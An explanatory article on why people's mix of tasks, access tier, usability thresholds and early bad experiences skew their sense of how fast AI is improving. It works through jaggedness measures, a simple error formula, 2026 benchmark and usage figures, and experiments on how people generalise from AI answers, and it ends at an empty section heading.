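# How a person's own mix of tasks skews their judgement of AI progress

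## Uneven ability, and the part of it one person sees

AI systems do some kinds of work far better than others, and they improve at different speeds in each. Few people see the whole range. A programmer mostly sees AI's work on code, an editor its work on prose, and an illustrator its work on pictures, and each judges how fast AI is improving from that work. These judgements can conflict even when each is accurate for that person's own tasks. The mistake is to apply them to AI in general.

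How much that step misleads depends on how unevenly AI improves and how much the person's tasks differ from the ones a general claim has to cover.

### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's ability across tasks that people find about equally hard. The word goes back to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and co-authors. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) credits that study with the observation that people can't tell whether AI can do a task from how hard it seems to them. Mollick also drew the idea as a diagram, which Toner explains in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Roughly, a line runs through tasks that seem similarly difficult to us, and some of them lie well within the AI's reach, some at its edge, and some beyond it.

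Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits Karpathy with coining the phrase, though the image of AI ability as jagged dates from 2023. Karpathy complained that AI does some things extremely well and fails badly at others, and "it's not always obvious which is which". Karpathy added that people's knowledge and problem-solving ability tend to rise together from birth to adulthood. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly writes that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this inference fails with AI.

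People's abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues measure a model against the pattern of abilities across a whole human population. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as that population would count as smooth.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) gave examples of systems that answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in an image, or fail to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. These examples go out of date quickly, so recent numbers are more useful.

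Scale Labs, which runs public leaderboards for AI models, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of long software-engineering jobs in open-source projects. The same model scores 55.4% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of things most adults can work out from a glance at a picture or short video. The paper *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes typical items, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars and why a person stopped running after a bus. Twenty human annotators, answering in free text as the models did, got 93.1% right.

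The comparison is not perfectly fair to the model. The human score is high partly by design, since reviewers kept only the 522 of 3,466 draft items whose answers they all accepted. The coding score also comes from an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many steps with tools on its own, while the visual score comes from direct answers. But a smaller gap remained when Guo and colleagues gave models tools for manipulating the images. Of the 8,573 failed answers they sorted by cause, about 53% were failures to perceive something visible, 41% were failures to infer something out of view, and only 5% were errors of logical deduction. So most of the failures did not involve the kind of reasoning that a programmer would see in their own work.

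On the Scale Labs leaderboards, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% on the same coding benchmark but 17.9 on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether agents can do economically valuable remote work.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a different pair of results to illustrate jaggedness: AI had won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time, against 90.1% for people. These results came from two different systems, Gemini Deep Think for the medal and GPT-5.4 High for the clocks, so they don't show how uneven either one is. The clock figure is also out of date. When the clock test, ClockBench, appeared in September 2025, the best model scored 13.3%, as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported. A year later the figure was 66.7%, still below people's 90.7%, according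 to Illingworth (2026) in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*.

Other weaknesses have disappeared much faster. In April 2026 Metz could still cite ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, as something ordinary untrained people can solve and leading AI systems cannot. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

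Does this mean that jaggedness is on its way out, and the problem with it? The economist Alex Imas told Metz that the valleys are closing. Toner thinks that large differences may well persist, for instance between tasks with results that are easy to check and tasks without. A measure that Morris and colleagues propose helps here, because it exposes something that both sides can overlook. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation:

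zᵢ = (model's score on task i − human average) / human standard deviation

Morris and colleagues cap extreme z-values, at 3 for example, so that one superhuman result cannot outweigh the rest. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped values across tasks. It is zero for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. They illustrate the method with two tasks, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, for an index of 0.91.

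The newer model's abilities are more even because its puzzle score rose by 1.49 standard deviations while its mathematics score rose by 0.30. Abilities can only even out if the weak ones improve faster than the strong ones. While that is happening, someone whose work relies on the model's weak abilities sees faster progress than someone whose work relies on its strong ones. Their impressions of the speed of progress will differ until the weak abilities stop catching up.

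### Task mix, level and pace

A person's *task mix* is the share of each kind of task in what they use AI for or watch it do. The *reference mix* is the share of each kind of task in everything a general claim about AI has to cover, such as all paid desk work. *Level* is how well AI does a set of tasks at a given time, and *pace* is how much that level changes over a given period. People who make claims about "AI progress" seldom name a reference mix, and choosing one is a separate problem.

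Let wᵢ be the share of task i in a person's mix, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let sᵢ be the rate at which AI succeeds at that task. Write Δsᵢ for the change in that rate over the period. Then:

pace the person sees = Σ wᵢ Δsᵢ

If the reference mix has shares vᵢ, the pace that a general claim should report is Σ vᵢ Δsᵢ. Subtract one from the other and the person's error is:

error = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) Δsᵢ

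The error is always zero in two cases. The first is when the person's mix matches the reference mix, because every bracket is then zero. The second is when every task improves by the same amount c, because the error is then c times (Σ wᵢ − Σ vᵢ), which is c times (1 − 1). For example, if AI were superb at code and hopeless at pictures, but improved by ten points a year at both, everybody would report ten points a year whatever they used it for. A person's mix can therefore skew their judgement of pace only if AI improves faster at some tasks than at others, however uneven its current ability is.

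Here is an invented example, with made-up success rates and an equal split as the reference mix.

| Task | Before | After | Gain in points | Programmer's share | Editor's share | Reference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 80% | 40 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1/3 |
| Writing | 70% | 75% | 5 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1/3 |
| Image editing | 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1/3 |

The programmer sees a gain of 0.7 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 30 points, and the editor sees a gain of 0.05 × 40 + 0.85 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.25 points. Equal shares of the three tasks would give a gain of 18.3 points. If each of them took their own figure as the pace of AI in general, the programmer would be 11.7 points too high and the editor 11.1 points too low.

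Neither has misjudged what they saw. Someone deciding how to run an editorial desk with that task mix is right to use 7.25 rather than 18.3. The editor goes wrong only by applying that figure to programmers or to desk work as a whole. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz that the enthusiasm over coding is likewise "not representative of everything AI does" because programmers can so easily check what works.

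Weighting the success rates themselves by the same shares gives the programmer a level that rises from 47% to 77%, and the editor one that rises from 66.5% to 73.75%. By the end, the two nearly agree about how good AI is, but they disagree about how fast it improved. The programmer, who started with the lower opinion, is more impressed by the speed. Two people can therefore argue at length about whether AI is "really improving" without noticing that they would rate it almost the same today.

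The formula also implies that the error cannot exceed the fraction of a person's tasks that would have to change for their mix to match the reference mix, multiplied by the gap between the fastest and slowest gains. For the programmer, the fraction is about 0.37 and the gap is 35 points, so the limit is about 12.8 points, close to the actual error of 11.7. Someone with a lopsided mix may still be nearly right if the tasks they overweight happen to improve at an average rate.

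The formula holds each task's share fixed, but people drop the tasks at which AI fails them. Somebody who tried a puzzle of the ARC-AGI-3 kind in July 2026, saw the model fail and never tried again would have cut that task's share to zero just before the success rate rose from under 8% to nearly 100%. The formula also assumes that everyone uses the same system. ARC Prize lists one small model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, at 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 on 5 November, twelve days before the 100% entry for GPT-6.2. Two people with the same mix of tasks can therefore see very different results because they use different systems.

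A harder problem is that some tasks have no agreed success rate. Reading a clock face has one right answer. Illingworth contrasts this with Claude's plan to offer a newsletter's paying subscribers an always-open chat server, which Claude called low maintenance. Illingworth judged that it would need hundreds of people posting and the host's constant presence, and did not build it. Such advice has no answer key, so sᵢ depends partly on the user's own standards, and two editors might score the same month of output differently.

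Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the profile its users perceive. Where the two differ, they suspect either that users cannot get the measured performance out of the product or that the benchmarks do not represent real-world tasks. A user's mix of tasks is another reason to expect a difference, because even if users were skilled and the benchmarks were perfect, each user would experience only the part of the profile that their own work draws on.

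### Thresholds and saturation

Most users do not value every ten-point gain equally, as the discussion so far has assumed. Someone who has to check and repair every result may find an AI that succeeds four times in five no more useful than one that succeeds twice in five, because in both cases it is quicker to do the work themselves. The *usability threshold* is the success rate below which a person treats AI as useless for a task. To someone with a threshold of 90%, a rise from 40% to 80% looks like no progress, while a rise from 85% to 92% looks like a large improvement.

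The formula can account for the threshold by counting each success rate as 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. The pace a person sees is then the change in the share of their work for which AI is usable. In the invented example, no task reaches a threshold of 90%, so the programmer and the editor both report no progress. At 78%, only coding reaches the threshold, so the usable share rises from zero to 70% of the programmer's work and from zero to 5% of the editor's. At 75%, writing reaches it too, and both report a rise from zero to 90%. Even with the same success rates, a few points' difference in the threshold people set can create or remove a disagreement about progress, so the threshold is a serious alternative to task mix as an explanation when two people disagree.

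Some evaluators now score in this all-or-nothing way. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents tax work that involves searching a client's records for issues the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it earns 95% of the points on the marking scheme, and the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. A model could improve from 60% to 90% of the points on every job and still have a pass rate of zero. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees. None of the six models met it on Epoch's work tasks, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. An employer with that standard could reasonably say that AI still cannot do the job, even as the index rises.

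Some researchers reported that abilities "emerge" abruptly as models grow, in ways nobody could predict from smaller models. Others, as Morris and colleagues note, replied that the abruptness came from the scoring, because steady improvement looks sudden under a metric that gives no credit until everything is right. A user with a high threshold unintentionally applies the same kind of metric.

Progress is also hard to see when a person's tasks are saturated, meaning that AI already does them well. A task with a 95% success rate can gain at most five percentage points. The economist Tyler Cowen described this effect in September 2025 in Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress*. Cowen argued that the best models already gave near-perfect answers to a wide range of everyday questions, and that those answers would not get much better. Answers to a question like the meaning of life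 can't improve much either, because the question is too loosely posed. Meanwhile, AI was advancing steadily on hard problems in mathematics and the biosciences, but ordinary people would not feel any benefit until after years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. Cowen expected many people to complain that progress had stalled, and thought they would be mostly wrong.

That division into finished tasks and distant ones leaves out the many tasks in between. Coding in 2025 was one of these, with plenty of room to improve and programmers who noticed each improvement immediately. But later results support the point about finished tasks well. Between GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 in September, the scores that ARC Prize lists rose from 97.5% to 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of its three puzzle tests, and from 92.5% to 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 they rose by 92 points. On Humanity's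 Sixth Sense, Guo and colleagues measured 30.0% for the best version of GPT-5.6 and 53.6% for the best version of GPT-6. Anyone whose work resembled ARC-AGI-1 would have had good reason to think that GPT-6 was barely an improvement.

Whether an ability looks saturated depends partly on what one counts. A rise in success rate from 95% to 99% adds four percentage points but removes four fifths of the failures. A person who asks one question at a time and reads the answer will find the difference hard to notice. But consider an agent that must get twenty independent steps right in a row, with no chance to go back. It finishes about 36% of its jobs at 95% per step, and about 82% at 99%.

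## The 2026 dispute between programmers and casual chatbot users

In April 2026 an X account called staysaasy claimed that people's awe at AI was "perfectly correlated" with how much they used it to code. Andrej Karpathy replied with a longer post arguing that two groups of people were talking past each other.

One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT in 2025 and still judged AI by it. They laughed at its blunders, such as the voice mode's muddled answer on whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The other group paid for the best coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had watched agents finish programming jobs that would normally take days or weeks. Karpathy wrote that these people suffered the most from "AI Psychosis". He is an extreme example, spending 16 hours a day giving commands to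 swarms of agents, according to Axios' *The three realities of AI*.

Karpathy gave no data for his claim of a perfect correlation. Even a strong correlation would not show which causes which, since people who already find AI exciting are more likely to try coding with it. But he also proposed causes, and there is evidence on each.

### Three causes in one argument

Karpathy's explanation is that people use weaker products, remember older ones, and give AI the kinds of tasks at which it has improved less.

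A person's *access tier* is the class of model and product they use, from free chat to paid agents. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from July 2026, cites OpenAI's count of more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly one in 18. Far fewer people run coding agents. Besides price, lack of awareness can keep people from using stronger models. In April, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that many people don't realise how weak the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode is. Its stated knowledge cutoff was April 2024, which Willison took as a sign that it was a GPT-4o-era model. Someone talking to it could easily assume that they were using OpenAI's best model.

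Outdated impressions can mislead even experts with paid access. In October 2025 Karpathy said in an interview that agents one might hire like an employee "just don't work", and that fixing them would take about a decade. Coding agents had also been unhelpful on nanochat, Karpathy's small home-made version of ChatGPT. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The ten-year estimate covered much more than coding, so this was not a complete reversal. But a programmer who gave up on coding agents in October would have had a badly outdated view of them by February.

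Only the remaining cause is about task mix. Karpathy argued that even someone paying $200 a month for AI would see less dramatic gains in search, writing and advice than in technical work.

A better subscription would correct an impression that came from a weak product, and trying again with a newer model would correct one that came from an old model. If an editor using the newest paid model still sees little improvement in its prose, while programmers see a lot in its code, their different mix of tasks is the likelier explanation. Nobody in the April exchange made this comparison.

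### Why code and mathematics improved fastest

Karpathy gave two reasons for the faster gains in technical work. One is a training method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which he described in December 2025 as that year's major new stage of training.

This training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The training program gives the model a problem whose solution a computer can check, such as fixing a bug in some code, and the model makes many attempts at it. An automatic checker runs tests on each attempt and marks it as a pass or a failure. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. In a common version of the method, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the average is 0.25. The two passes are 0.75 above the average, so the program adjusts the model to make attempts like them more likely. The six failures are 0.25 below it, so attempts like them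 become less likely. Over many problems, the model learns methods that tend to pass, such as breaking a calculation into steps.

If all eight attempts fail, none scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy listed three conditions for this kind of practice. A model must be able to start again from the beginning, make many attempts, and have each attempt scored automatically. Fixing a bug meets all three. Advice on whether to change careers meets none, because a person can't live the same five years repeatedly and no program can score the result. Writing is in between, because a model can draft an essay a thousand times, but somebody or something has to judge which draft is best.

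The other reason is that businesses pay well for coding tools, so, according to Karpathy, AI companies put the largest part of their teams to work on them. Karpathy is well placed to know, but he gave no figures for staff or spending.

Checkable rewards don't seem to explain the whole pattern. Reading a clock is as easy to check as fixing a bug, yet the best models still get about a third of clocks wrong. Companies may have little reason to train models to read clocks, which would fit Karpathy's point about money, or the models' weakness at interpreting images may be harder to train away.

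Progress has also been uneven within programming. Karpathy complained that agents kept misinterpreting nanochat's unusual code because they had been trained on more typical code from the internet. They did much better on boilerplate, which is common online. Progress therefore depends on the supply of similar examples as well as on the checker.

Saturation, as Tyler Cowen described it, is a more direct rival explanation. On this account, simple factual answers were already so good that casual users would have seen little improvement whatever the training method. Saturation explains less about people who still find AI's writing poor, because AI still has plenty of room to improve at writing.

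Claude users who answered a 2026 Anthropic survey also expected about the same pace of AI progress over the next year, whatever their occupation. If everyone were projecting their own field's recent gains forward, their expectations would probably have differed by occupation.

### What people use AI for

Coding is a small part of what most people see AI do. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 49% had used chatbots and 24% used them daily. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42% of all adults. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work. A quarter of all adults used them for fun, and a fifth for medical advice.

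Records of ChatGPT use show a similar pattern. In October 2026 OpenAI released data on a million requests a month from adult consumers. A language model had sorted the requests by topic. The table shows the changes that *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from this data.

| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
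| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The work-related share of requests also fell, from 51.6% to 32.2%. These figures leave out business accounts and Codex, so they don't show that people code less with AI. Some programmers may have moved from the chat window to agents. If so, the people still using ordinary chat see even less of the work that impresses programmers.

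Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that US volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of conversations about politics and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Programmers, by contrast, usually find out within minutes whether their code runs. Ease of checking affects the dispute because it helps companies train the model and helps users notice when the model has improved.

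A person's job only roughly predicts what they see of AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed US workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did regularly and which they used AI for. Use was highest in management and professional jobs and for tasks such as data analysis and writing, and lowest in personal services and manual work. In a column of the same title, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (2026) described AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who perform them.

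Two people with the same job title often have very different experiences of AI, or one has none. In *Why Smart People Can’t Agree on Whether AI Is a Revolution*, the essayist Alberto Romero (2026) describes two lawyers. One has AI draft briefs, applies twenty years of judgement to the drafts, and gets a lot out of it. The other tests it on the subtlest question they know and concludes that it is overhyped.

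Bick and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with chat records. A program that sorts chats usually doesn't have the user's occupation, so it tends to put chats into generic categories. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were labelled as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a separate task. A lawyer and a scientist who are each polishing a draft may both be counted under editing. Bick and colleagues also compared how much AI use their survey and chat records from three companies assigned to each task, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The broad topics in the table are safer to rely on than a detailed list of work tasks, but nobody yet has a precise measure of the average person's task mix.

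Among Claude's users, the effect of task mix is hard to separate from that of access tier. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, conversations in ordinary chat and in Cowork, an agent for general office work, most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Opus, the strongest model class in these data, served only 10% of those conversations but 54% of sessions in Claude Code. The programmers were using a better model as well as giving it different work, so if they are more impressed than people who ask for recipes, either difference could be the reason.

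The product also mattered. Anthropic rated each session from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided on its own. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and still 0.26 points higher when both products ran on Sonnet, a cheaper class of model. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for the same kind of output had one human prompt. Two writers might end up with similar articles even though the Claude Code user had watched AI do the whole job while the chat or Cowork user had corrected it throughout.

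### Why early failures last

Free users could correct an outdated impression by trying again, but many don't. Romero compares them to someone whose friend hands them a magic wand. The wand produces a mediocre document, and the friend then explains that a better wand costs $20 a month. Most people would hand back the first wand without buying the better one.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general mechanism the hot stove effect. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. They discover that they have overrated something because they keep using it, but they never find out that they have underrated something they stopped using.

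The effect does not require anyone to quit completely, as Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed. Suppose that a tool is on average exactly as useful as doing the work by hand, and count that average as zero. Results vary from job to job with a standard deviation of σ. A person tries the tool k times, then h more times if the average so far is above zero, and only l more times if it is below. For normally distributed results, the expected value of their final average is:

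bias = −σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

If people try a tool twice, then ten more times after a good start or once more after a bad one, the bias is −0.141 when σ = 1. About 59% of them end up with a negative opinion of a tool whose true average is zero. If they stop after a bad start (l = 0), the bias is −0.235.

This happens because later tries dilute a lucky start much more than an unlucky one. Someone whose first two results average +1 tries ten more times and can expect a final average of about 0.17, while someone whose first two average −1 tries only once more and can expect to finish at about −0.67. Everyone in the example takes a plain average of all the results they have seen, which is a reasonable way to judge.

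The bias grows in proportion to σ, so erratic results produce more bias than steady ones with the same average. This matters for AI because its results are uneven. In Denrell's model, the tool stays the same and the bias fades as a person gathers more results. But AI keeps improving after people stop using it, so even an opinion that was accurate at the time goes out of date.

People can be slow to change their judgement even when they have the information they need. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) had 525 people choose 100 times between a certain 250 points and a gamble for 500 points or nothing. The chance of winning the gamble rose steadily from 1% to 100% for some people and fell from 100% to 1% for others. The gamble was worth the same overall in both cases, but people chose it 35% of the time when it was improving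 and 55% of the time when it was getting worse. Those with the improving gamble stuck with the safe option well after the gamble had become the better choice, even when they could see how many points it would have given them each time. By analogy, showing sceptics other people's successes with AI may change their minds only slowly.

Experiments with AI itself find smaller effects. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and making one, three or five errors. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, which suggests that a blunder like the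 one about the car wash may put people off no more than any other error.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied how people revise their beliefs after AI advice. Participants changed their estimates in response to advice 10.7% of the time if the previous advice had contradicted something they were sure of, and 22.0% of the time otherwise. But the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, after the researchers controlled for differences between people, rounds and starting beliefs.

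Interviewees in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) who felt that AI let them do more did not cut back much on using it after errors, even when the errors had serious consequences. AI gave an American medical student a wrong figure in some investment advice, and the student noticed only much later. The student had never trusted AI, so the error did not reduce their trust.

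Most people who don't use chatbots may not have had a bad experience with one. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of the 51% of US adults who never use them. Of these non-users, 60% named lack of interest as a major reason, while 45% named distrust of the answers. The survey did not separate people who had tried a chatbot and quit from those who had never started. 67% thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, so few of them will gather new evidence of their own.

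### Skilled users who remain unimpressed or opposed

Karpathy's two groups leave out people who know the tools well and still aren't won over. Some of them object to AI because they accept that it is powerful. Axios calls these people "resisters" and says they understand AI, think they know where it is going and want no part of it. It distinguishes them from power users and from doubters who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots.

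Axios's examples include a Meta engineer who announced in a viral post that they were "done with tech", but also protests against data centres and two violent attacks. Axios gives no evidence that the attackers knew AI well. Jacob Coxon, whose case is described in Axios's *Behind the Curtain*, is a clearer example. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Paying for a more capable chatbot would not have changed Coxon's mind. People like Coxon may fully agree with Karpathy about how fast AI is improving and disagree only about whether it should improve that fast.

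Other skilled users doubt how capable the AI is. Willison, who is enthusiastic about coding with AI, warned in March 2025 against building production software by accepting whatever code the model writes. Willison argued that most software engineering consists of changing existing systems, which requires someone to understand the code. Agents have improved enormously since then, but the argument also reveals a limit of checkable rewards. A test that shows a program works today can't easily show whether a colleague will be able to understand and change it in two years. So even programming includes work that is hard to check, and a programmer who does a lot of it has reason to be less impressed than one who builds prototypes. Programmers have also sometimes misjudged how much time AI saves them.

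Sceptics can also fairly object to the advice to try a newer model, because if enthusiasts blame every failure on the wrong version, no experience could count against their view. Karpathy avoids this problem by predicting that even the best model will disappoint people in some kinds of work. But he also treats paying, technical users as the ones who see AI as it is. Although these users know more about what the strongest systems can do with code, their experience is also a skewed sample of desk work.

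## Experiments on what people infer from the tasks they have seen

A programmer who has watched an AI agent finish a week's worth of coding in an afternoon has no direct evidence of how it would edit a novel. To judge AI in general, they have to guess how it would do, and they may base that guess largely on the coding or hardly at all. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have run experiments on guesses of this kind. Most of the experiments used models that are now outdated, so the models' scores are only of historical interest, but the way people make these guesses has probably changed less.

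### Consultants and a task built to fail

The best-known of these experiments, reported by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, others had GPT-4, and the rest had GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it. The results came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in the journal Organization Science in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

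About half of the consultants received 18 tasks that suited GPT-4. The tasks were set at an imaginary shoe company and included proposing new products and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher.

The other half received a single problem, which the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a clothing company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI, and the training in prompting did not help.

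The brand problem was designed in 2023 for GPT-4 to get wrong, so it doesn't show what models can do in late 2026. The more durable finding is that skilled professionals relied on the model for a problem it couldn't solve. The problem looked like ordinary consulting work, and they couldn't tell from it that the model would fail. Anyone who had known could have ignored the model and done as well as the people without it.

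The experiment did not measure what the consultants believed about AI. Each of them did only one kind of task, and nobody asked them to predict how well the model would do on the other kind. A consultant who had just done the 18 shoe tasks would presumably have had a higher opinion of GPT-4 than one who had worked on the brand problem and later learned the answer, but this is a guess.

### What one answer tells people about another

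Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, directly measured how people generalise from one task to another. Each participant first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a certain question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The size of the revision shows how far the participant generalised from that answer. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law and moral philosophy to tracking which footballers had swapped positions.

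Vafa and colleagues call the rule that links what a person has seen to what they then expect the *human generalisation function*. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not change what they expected in arithmetic. To find more cases where people did revise their estimates, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would cause a revision, and favoured those pairs in later rounds. The final collection of 18,972 examples therefore contains far more revisions than a random sample would.

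People were more likely to revise their views after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT predicted a 46% chance of a revision in the first case and 32% in the second. Since BERT had learned from the enriched collection, the gap between those figures is more informative than their size.

A more capable model can be worse to use when people generalise from what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user has ten questions of each of the three kinds. The user sees that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, gives it just those ten questions, and gets ten right answers. The stronger model seems good at maths in general, so the user gives it all thirty. It gets twenty right, but the user doesn't know which ten are wrong.

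To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's expectations with the models' actual answers. Let y be 1 if the model gets a question right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let b be the chance of success that a person expects after seeing one other answer. Each question scores:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Confidence earns points when the model is right, and doubt earns points when it is wrong. The weight α reflects how costly mistakes are. At α = 1, it suits someone who will use the model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, and at α = 99 someone who wants to be 99% sure. After averaging, the researchers rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. These are the scores for four of the eight models, of which Alpaca is one of the smallest:

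| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranks first of the eight models for a relaxed user and last for a very cautious one. In the bottom row, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt that it would answer those questions correctly. A score of 0.38 means that, on average, people would have given the model a better than 60% chance of getting them right.

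The reversal is small. GPT-4 still led at 90%, and Alpaca led by only 0.013 at 99%. BERT also estimated the expectations from people judging unnamed models, not from people who had spent a month with GPT-4.

Most of these results suggest that people are cautious about carrying a judgement from one subject to another, but an earlier experiment suggests that they are less cautious when judging AI than when judging other people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI partners that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners. Two thirds of participants then saw the true scores.

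Participants who never saw the true scores guessed that an AI partner had beaten them by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, and that a human partner had beaten them by 0.8. To work out how people pictured their partner's strengths, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method that psychologists also apply to standardised tests. It treats a score as depending on ability minus difficulty:

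estimated score = f(partner's perceived ability − perceived difficulty of the set)

One version of their model represented the partner with a single ability, and another used a separate ability for each topic. Separate abilities predicted participants' guesses better, for both human and AI partners. So people noticed that a partner could be good at one topic and bad at another. But they expected an AI's four abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, even after seeing scores that gave them no reason to expect this.

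After the first round of four sets, participants lowered their estimates of the weaker AI partners by similar amounts in all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. Disappointment with the AI in one topic apparently led them to lower their estimates even in topics where it had done better than they expected.

The experiment ran in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, so few participants are likely to have had much experience of chatbots. The AI partners were research models that most people have never heard of. Their abilities were no more correlated than the human partners' were, because the researchers had matched the two topic by topic. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI's abilities are generally more correlated than a person's.

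The two studies can be reconciled. A single answer about a sitcom is poor evidence about arithmetic, and people are right to ignore it. Somebody who has seen the scores of several dozen answers, or who uses AI at work every day, has a much firmer impression of how good "the AI" is, and that impression can extend to more kinds of task. Nobody has yet tested how far it extends from one occupation to another.

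### Human difficulty as a guide to AI

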